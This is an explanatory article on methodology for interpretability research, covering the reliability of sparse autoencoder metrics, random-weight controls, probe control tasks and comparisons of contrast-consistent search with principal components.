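| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 |
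| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

If a paper reports a TPP score of 0.15 for a new design and 0.09 for an old one, with 50 latents removed and one run of each, the gap of 0.06 could be noise. The same gap in sae-probes would be many times the threshold. The thresholds are a rule of thumb, since the noise varied by up to a factor of two between the four SAEs Chanin tried. They also cover only the noise in the evaluation. Training the same design again produces a slightly different SAE, which adds more variation.

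The second test followed SAEs through training. An SAE that has seen more data should usually be better, so a good score should rise. Chanin trained four SAEs of different designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at intervals. Most scores rose, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the evaluation removed 50 latents or more. At SCR's usual setting of 10 latents, the SCR score still fell for two of the four.

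Chanin then tested SAEs that differ only slightly, as competing designs often do. He trained four variants of one design, each with three random seeds, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant and how much from the seed or when it was measured. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants. Four of these measure how well the SAE rebuilds activations and how many of its latents are in use. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentangle score. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, each seed produced a different best variant. With four variants, this would happen 38 per cent of the time by chance, so the best variant in a single run of these evaluations is more or less random.

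A falling score is not conclusive by itself, because training might really make an SAE worse in the respect that TPP measures, perhaps by spreading a concept over more latents. The third test addresses this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and measured how closely each dictionary matched the true directions. Sparse probing scores tracked this match well, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9. TPP had a correlation of about zero when it removed 10 latents and 0.60 when it removed 500, but at 500 its score falls during training. TPP also correlated better with directions that the SAEs were too small to learn than with those they could learn. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at 10 latents and −0.64 at 500. Even at 10, it ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

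Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the evaluations. The case against TPP and against SCR with many latents is strong because separate tests support it. The case against SCR at its usual setting is weaker. At that setting, SCR scores correlated with the truth on the main artificial dataset, though the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on variants of that dataset. The third test could not include RAVEL or auto-interpretability, because artificial activations have no accompanying text. The second test used only one language model.

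Chanin also deliberately damaged a working SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each latent kept its pattern of activity but had another latent's direction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857, while RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The first two scores depend only on when latents are active. Steering a model requires the directions too, so the shuffled SAE would be broken for that purpose even though its auto-interpretability score is unchanged.

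### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

An undamaged SAE could still have latents that are easy to describe but poor at steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how closely interpretability and steering performance are related. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and gave each SAE an auto-interpretability score and a steering score.

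To compute the steering score, the researchers took 100 latents per SAE and added each latent's direction to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept in the latent's description, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a model that just repeats "cake" would get no credit for mentioning cake. They tried six steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and measured its score on five others.

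They then compared the SAEs in pairs and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298 between interpretability score and steering performance. Leaving ties aside, this means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score steers better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if tau were 0. In the conference version that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, the 95 per cent interval for tau runs from 0.16 to 0.42, or 58 to 71 per cent of pairs.

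An SAE's interpretability score is associated with how well it steers, but a developer who used the score to choose between two SAEs for steering would pick the worse one about one time in three. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54), and there was no clear association among those with around 500 or more latents active per token. When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions, which are the ones a practitioner would want to use, the correlation vanished.

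A steering score based on five test instructions is noisy, and noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But both scores depend on the latent's description. If the description is wrong, the latent will probably fail both tests, so some of the correlation may come from shared errors in the descriptions rather than from any link between clarity and control.

### Locating facts, and measuring safety

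Research on editing facts in models, such as changing a model so that it places the Space Needle in Rome, produced a similar surprise. Researchers had located facts with causal tracing. They added noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations at one layer and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. If it recovered most of the way, they took this as a sign that the fact was stored around that layer, and edited the weights nearby.

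*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. How well an edit worked depended heavily on the layer, but knowing the tracing result for the particular fact did almost nothing to improve the prediction. Tracing may correctly identify where information about the Space Needle passes through the model, but an edit at another layer can still succeed because it only has to change the model's final output.

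Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for the components that retrieve a fact and found that edits confined to them held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to teach the model the old fact again. The 2023 result is therefore evidence against using causal tracing to guide editing, but it doesn't rule out other ways of locating knowledge.

The other case concerns scores for whole models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks meant to measure safety actually measure how capable a model is. They took the first principal component of many models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning as a capability score, then correlated it with the same models' scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was weak for some benchmarks but high for many, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models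 repeat common misconceptions.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But an improvement on it may come partly from capability rather than safety work. Suppose a new model scores 72 on a safety benchmark where its predecessor scored 60, and models with the new one's general capability usually score 70. The developer's safety work might account for 2 of the 12 points. Anyone who reports a gain on such a benchmark should compare the model with others of similar capability, just as they would compare a probe with a baseline.

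### What intrinsic metrics are good for

Intrinsic metrics are still worth using, partly because they are quick to compute. In Chanin's audit, the basic reconstruction scores took 5 to 15 minutes per SAE on one high-end processor, once the language model's activations were stored, while RAVEL, SCR and TPP took 20 to 40 minutes each. That difference adds up during development, when a team may train dozens of SAEs.

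A method's own scores can also be very stable. Among the four SAEs of different designs, the spread in explained variance was 14 times as large as its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. For auto-interpretability the ratio was 1.8, which makes it hard to tell from a single checkpoint which SAE is best. The four similar variants also ranked in the same order by explained variance with all three seeds.

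These measures are probably most useful for finding faults. Explained variance would reveal the shuffled decoder at once, even though the auto-interpretability score does not change. A plot of how often each latent is active shows which are always on, and a count of those that are never active shows how much of the dictionary is wasted. A bad result on one of these checks is a good reason to fix the SAE before testing anything else, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the SAE works well, because SAEs can have high explained variance while recovering few true features, and newer designs with better reconstruction have not made better probes. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAE research should put much less effort into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more into understanding what holds SAEs back on downstream tasks.

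Two stable scores can also rank variants differently. With every seed, one of Chanin's four variants scored best on explained variance and another scored best on sae-probes with five latents. Either score gives a developer a repeatable way to choose between those two variants, but the developer first has to decide what the SAE is for.

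## Run the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain whose signal seemed to track the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 tests each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will come out positive in any brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this episode, because several interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

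A random control applies the same kind of test to an interpretability method by running the whole method on something that can't contain what the researchers are looking for.

### What to randomize

Each choice tests something different. In the table, embeddings are the lists of numbers a model starts from, one list for each token in its vocabulary.

| Randomize | Keep | What it means if the score stays as high |
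|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | The architecture and the texts | The score doesn't depend on anything the model learned |
| All weights except the embeddings | The architecture, the texts and the embeddings | The score needs nothing the model learned beyond its embeddings |
| The labels | The activations and the classifier | The classifier can reach this score without a real link between activations and labels |
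| The axes, by rotating all activations at random | The distances and angles between activations | The result isn't specific to individual neurons |
| One part of the method | The trained model and the rest of the method | The score doesn't depend on what that part learns |

A control is uninformative if it leaves intact everything the method uses. A random rotation mixes each neuron with all the others but loses no information, so a logistic regression trained on the rotated activations would do just as well. That result would not count against the claim that a layer contains information about harm. But a random rotation is a fair test of the claim that a single neuron has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar test when they showed annotators random directions in BERT.

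### From random runs to a p-value

Suppose a probe for harmful requests reaches an accuracy of 0.80 on a trained model. The researchers randomize the model's weights 99 times, train a new probe on each copy, and find that three of the 99 probes reach 0.80 or more. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random runs scoring at least as high) / (number of random runs + 1)

which here gives (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. If training made no difference to the probe, the trained model would be just one more random model. Its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top four 4 per cent of the time. If none of the random probes had reached 0.80, p would be 0.01, the lowest value that 99 runs can give. Nineteen random runs are enough to reach 0.05.

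This reasoning works only if the random runs repeat every choice the researchers made. A team that probes 12 layers and reports the best one must also take the best of 12 layers in each random run. Suppose it instead tests each layer separately and reports the lowest p-value. If there is nothing to find and the layers vary independently, the chance that at least one layer gives 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46. The salmon analysis had the same problem, with thousands of volumes instead of 12 layers.

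A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If 99 random models all score between 0.76 and 0.78, a trained model at 0.79 gets p = 0.01, even though training has added very little. Researchers should report the gap between the trained model and the random models alongside the p-value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes on BERT, using 100 copies of the model with random weights. When the probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because even random embeddings differ from word to word. A probe can therefore learn that "table" is usually a noun, and this information survives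 a pass through random layers. The comparison with random copies shows what training added. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that training added nothing, though, and for the film reviews the gap between the trained model and the random copies did grow in the later layers.

Another of the paper's experiments kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The probes tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using the embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open model, they captured about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Using the output of the random layers, they captured about 38 per cent, and they did clearly better with the trained model's last layers than with the random ones. So the trained layers do add some geographic information, but a large part of the probes' success comes from the embeddings.

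Some researchers would rather judge explanations by how useful they are on concrete tasks. The paper supports that aim but points out that a practical benchmark can also produce false positives if nobody runs a control. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Researchers used random controls on image classifiers before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for a classifier's decision, and people often judged these maps by how convincing they looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all. They replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step.

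Plain gradients measure how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. They gave very different maps once the team randomized the weights. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values along the way, gave the same maps no matter how much of the network the team randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

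For a method called Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. After they had randomized several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the maps scored as similar on measures that ignored the sign of each pixel's value, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the answer. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

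Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels until the classifiers matched those labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images, which was possible only by memorizing them. On images of handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, so anyone looking only at the resulting map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how far these failures generalize. If a picture contains a single object, a map that outlines the object will look right for almost any classifier, so the paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test. Its maps focused on the relevant object and looked different from those of a random model. Its failure in 2018 was real but depended partly on the images. A random control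 tests a method on particular data, so researchers should choose data on which a working method and a broken one would give different results.

### Random labels for probes

A probe is trained, so it may learn the answers instead of reading them from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. To build one for parts of speech, researchers give every word a random label and use that label wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might become an adverb throughout the training and test data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could score well on the real task by learning that "walk" is usually a verb, without using any information about its role in the sentence.

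The measure is called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that gets 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests it is good at memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer a simple probe when studying what the activations contain.

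Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to the control task used to measure selectivity. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible model for the control task memorizes the vocabulary and guesses the most frequent label for any new word, so the task doesn't resemble language much. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, and report that it doesn't need the same tuning.

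*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports contradictory results for a new kind of probe. The probe reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. But the control task only requires knowing which word a token is, and activations usually carry that information, so high accuracy on the task can come from the activations as well as from the probe's own capacity.

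Control labels can be adapted to the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict which ones will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which shows how well the probe can detect position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so the probe can still learn that early positions succeed more often, but not which activations at a given position succeed. For all 50 probes, the real labels gave a higher AUC than the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

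The same approach would work for harmful requests. If most of the harmful examples mention weapons, a researcher can shuffle the labels among requests on the same topic. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the topic, so the difference between its AUC and the real probe's AUC measures how much the real probe detects beyond the topic.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-weights control to SAEs trained on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The team trained SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In one set of copies, they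 kept the trained embeddings. For each SAE, a language model explained 100 randomly chosen latents and then judged whether highlighted tokens fitted the explanations.

In many settings, the SAEs on random models scored about as well as those on trained ones, in both auto-interpretability and reconstruction. Scores were closest for the larger models. For the smallest, SAEs on the random versions scored relatively low, which fits earlier Anthropic work that found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

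The team also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so "Tuesday" had a different embedding each time it occurred. The auto-interpretability score fell almost to chance. A model with random layers and consistent embeddings therefore scored much better than one with trained layers and inconsistent embeddings, so the score seems to depend largely on whether the same word produces a similar activation each time. A random network preserves this consistency, so an SAE trained on it can have a latent that is active only on "Tuesday", which a language model can describe very easily.

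After the paper appeared, other interpretability researchers argued online that the grading procedure explained the result, because latents tied to one token are the easiest to grade. Heap and colleagues have evidence that supports this. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise. The average auto-interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference. Entropy couldn't replace that score, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

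The comparison between trained and random models also depends on the data. In earlier research on board-game models, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words. A random network can pass that structure on without having learned it, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not show up in the input in the same way.

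### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE and left the language model unchanged. Before doing so, they tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from a list of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

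When all features were equally common, three of the four designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The team thinks the stricter rule makes it harder for training to find other ways of rebuilding the activations.

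In a more realistic version of the experiment, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. This is partly because the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data without the rest.

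For real activations, the team built three handicapped SAEs and gave them the same data and settings as the normal ones.

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it starts with. The encoder can still learn when each latent should be active and how strongly.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide what a latent responds to stay random. Training can adjust the threshold at which the latent becomes active, and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.
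- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely and each direction can move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or higher.

The headline comparison is between the trained SAE and whichever handicapped version scored best on each metric. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the trained one, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The full results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs, are less even.

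| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

No handicapped SAE matches the trained one on every measure in the table. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing, as Chanin's shuffled decoder did, because only editing uses the decoder's directions. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

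The best editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are only partly random. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. At that angle, a direction of length 1 consists of 0.8 of its starting direction plus 0.6 of a perpendicular direction that training can set freely. It can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, which still leaves room for a learned part of 0.31, editing fell to 0.681 and probing to 0.637. These SAEs still did well with tightly limited directions, but those directions were partly learned.

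The editing score also has a high baseline. It is RAVEL's disentangle score, the average of success at changing the intended fact and at leaving others alone. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so it scores 0.5. The trained SAE beats that by 0.22 and the frozen decoder by only 0.05. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored just 0.51 to 0.53. One handicapped SAE on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. Those two layers can't show whether random parts are as good as trained ones, because almost nothing worked there.

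Interpretability also has a chance level of 0.5, since half the test texts activated the latent and half did not. The handicapped SAEs scored well above that, which is probably the team's strongest result against a metric. It agrees with what Heap and colleagues found by randomizing the model instead.

### What a matched control discredits

If random and trained SAEs get the same score, the metric is the first thing to doubt. Trained SAEs may be better in some way that it doesn't measure, as the entropy results suggest. The equal score removes a reason to believe that the method works, without being evidence that it fails. Korznikov and colleagues likewise interpret their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

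Evidence against a method has to come from a test that a working method would pass. The artificial data provide such a test, and three designs failed it. It is less certain how far this result applies to language models. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real concepts. They were also crowded, with 20 active features for every 100 numbers, while the SAE for Gemma used about 7 latents for every 100 (160 for 2,304). The team repeated the test on a separate set of artificial data with related features, and TopK again did best. But TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its handicapped versions again came close to the trained one.

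One objection to the frozen controls is that SAEs might represent concepts in groups of latents, so testing single latents would underrate them. The probing results with five latents give this some support, since the trained SAE's lead over the best handicapped one grows from 0.03 to 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues consider the gap modest and point out that researchers label and steer with individual latents, so the objection, if right, would undermine the main uses of SAEs.

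If random versions of a method match it on every metric its developers rely on, the developers have no evidence left that it works, even if the metrics are at fault. The SAE results don't go that far, because explained variance and some of the probing and editing scores did distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. The team recommends that anyone proposing a new design train all three handicapped versions alongside it, repeat the runs where possible, and report the gap for each metric separately. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so training the three handicapped versions once adds 36 hours. Ninety-nine random runs would take nearly 1,200 hours, so p-values from many runs are more practical for probes than for SAEs.

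### A control that fell far behind

In a medical imaging study, a control model with random weights matched trained models on one metric and clearly failed on another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models for 909,873 CT and MRI images. BiomedParse was built for medical images and DINOv3 for images in general. The control was BiomedParse with random weights. They tried 32 SAE settings on each of the three models.

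Explained variance ranged from 0.89 to 0.94 for BiomedParse, from 0.65 to 0.84 for DINOv3, and from 0.59 to 0.92 for the random model, so reconstruction alone could not reliably distinguish the random model from a trained one. The team then used the SAE latents to classify anatomy in the images. The best SAEs reached an AUC of about 0.82 for BiomedParse (90 per cent of the original 0.907) and 0.85 for DINOv3 (93 per cent of 0.912). The random model reached only 0.61 to 0.65, so its latents were of little use for recognizing organs.

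The team used only one random model, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5 however large the gap. A difference of about 0.2 in AUC across 32 settings is still convincing, because another set of random weights is unlikely to recognize anatomy. The results are less clear for the team's measure of whether latents correspond to single concepts. The random model scored 0.04 to 0.20, DINOv3 0.36 to 0.71, and BiomedParse 0.04 to 0.39, so BiomedParse's worst settings were no better than random.

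This control shows that the image models learned something useful and that classification can detect it. It is weaker evidence of what the SAEs contribute. The SAE latents beat the random control, but a classifier using the image models' original outputs was more accurate than one using the latents.

Beating a random control also doesn't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the control a low bar and gives a small example. A model copies its input into two components, A and B, and answers yes if either is on. One researcher switches off B, sees no change, and concludes that the answer depends only on A. Another switches off A and concludes the same about B. Both explanations would do better than chance, but each is incomplete. To find the mistake, the researchers have to turn on A while the input is off, then do the same with B. The model answers yes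 each time, so both components matter.

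## Compare with principal components when labels are missing

A linear probe needs labelled examples, but people can't label a model's answer to a hard research question if they can't judge whether it is true. Even when they can, a probe trained on their judgements may learn to predict what people believe instead of what the model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. Principal components don't need labels either, so they are the obvious baseline for CCS.

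### Contrast pairs and the two-part loss

CCS turns each yes–no question into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activation φ for the last token of each. One text is true and the other false, but the researchers don't need to know which.

The two activations also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS normalises each group by subtracting its average:

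φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ that of all the "No" texts. A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a number p between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

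The squared bracket is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gives 0.5 would also make it zero, so the confidence loss, on the right, penalises a pair unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the total loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

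To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in the first case. The loss doesn't determine whether a high value means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and reported the more accurate one. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels.

### The comparisons in the original paper

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, with about nine prompts for each. They balanced the datasets so that both answers were equally common. Their main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever answer the model assigns a higher probability. Since models' predictions are often skewed towards one answer, they also calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer made up half of the predictions.

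| Method | Uses labels | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | 67.2 |
| Top principal component of the differences | No | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search on the differences | No | 70.2 |
| CCS | No | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7 |

The averages leave out one model, T0, which was trained on nine of the ten datasets. The headline result is a gain of 4.0 points over calibrated zero-shot. This is the harder baseline, since the gain over uncalibrated zero-shot is 8.4 points.

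Burns and colleagues also tested two simple alternatives to their own loss. Both start from the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for each pair. One finds the direction along which these differences vary most and classifies each pair by which side of zero it falls on. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. They took the good results of both methods as a sign that truth is salient, meaning easy to find in the activations.

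The results also show that the new loss added little. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that principal components are roughly 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS, which suggests that the contrast pairs do much of the work. That ratio makes the methods look closer than they are, because guessing would be 70 per cent as effective (50/71.2). It is more informative to ask how much of the gain over calibrated zero-shot the principal component achieves:

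(70.1 − 67.2) / (71.2 − 67.2) ≈ 0.73

So almost three quarters of the gain remains without the CCS loss. The other 1.1 points may be partly noise, since the paper reports a standard error of up to 0.8 points for such an average. The gap also varies between models, with the principal component 3.6 points better than CCS on RoBERTa and 3.3 points worse on UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions.

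Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. They present this as early evidence that CCS can find what a model knows when its output is wrong. But bimodal search also rose, from 80.0 to 83.4, and the principal component's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, so most of the robustness doesn't depend on the CCS loss. No other model's zero-shot accuracy fell by more than 3 points, and Burns and colleagues note that starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect.

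### Change one ingredient at a time

Unlike zero-shot prompting, CCS uses activations instead of the model's output, uses contrast pairs, normalises them, and has its own loss. Comparing CCS's score of 71.2 with zero-shot prompting's 67.2 can't show which of these differences caused the gain. To find out, researchers should change one and keep the rest the same. Replacing CCS with the principal component changes only the loss, provided both methods get the same pairs, normalisation, layer and token, and the same help in deciding which side is "true".

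A little algebra explains why it comes so close. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

variance of (s⁺ − s⁻) = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 × average of (s⁺s⁻)

The squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which also tends to lower the confidence loss. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which also tends to lower the consistency loss. A high-variance direction therefore already tends to give confident and consistent scores.

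Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B. The consistency loss, which gives the method its name, contributed less than the confidence loss, which was added to prevent a useless solution. On five datasets where CCS works well, accuracy was 87 to 100 per cent with both terms, 81 to 100 per cent with only the confidence loss, and 60 to 70 per cent with only the consistency loss.

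They then checked whether the confidence loss did anything besides prevent that solution. They prevented the solution by other means, fixing the length of the probe's weights and removing directions in which the training data didn't vary. The consistency loss alone still reached only 58 to 74 per cent. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, which are the first few principal components.

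Principal components can still fail where CCS succeeds. On the token containing the answer, the two methods scored within a point of each other on the same five datasets. On the full stop after it, the principal component dropped to between 51 and 56 per cent on three of them, while CCS stayed between 92 and 98. Testing only the answer token would have missed this difference. Schouten and Bloem think the principal component had found a direction that varied a lot for other reasons. Their method looks for directions along which the differences vary more than the activations. It scored 93 to 99 per cent on those three datasets, without the CCS loss or its dependence on random starting weights.

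Removing one ingredient at a time can also mislead when two ingredients serve the same purpose. Taking out either one may change nothing, even though the method needs at least one of them, as with the model that answers yes if either of two components is on. Researchers who suspect this should remove both together.

### When the largest difference is a distractor

Both CCS and principal components can find the wrong concept. Suppose activations have two entries, and four contrast pairs have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first entry tracks a distractor and the second tracks truth. The variance is 9 along the distractor and 1 along truth, so the first principal component follows the distractor and explains 9/(9 + 1) = 90 per cent of the variance. Classifying the pairs by this component gets two right and two wrong.

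The CCS loss doesn't help here. If the two activations in each pair are exact opposites, their scores are 1.5 and −1.5 along the distractor, and 0.5 and −0.5 along truth. The consistency loss is zero for both directions. For a probe with weights of length 1, the confidence loss is about 0.03 along the distractor and 0.14 along truth, so minimizing the CCS loss also selects the distractor. With longer weights, the confidence loss is close to zero along both directions, so it barely distinguishes them. The second principal component would be perfect, but there is no way to identify it as the right one without labels.

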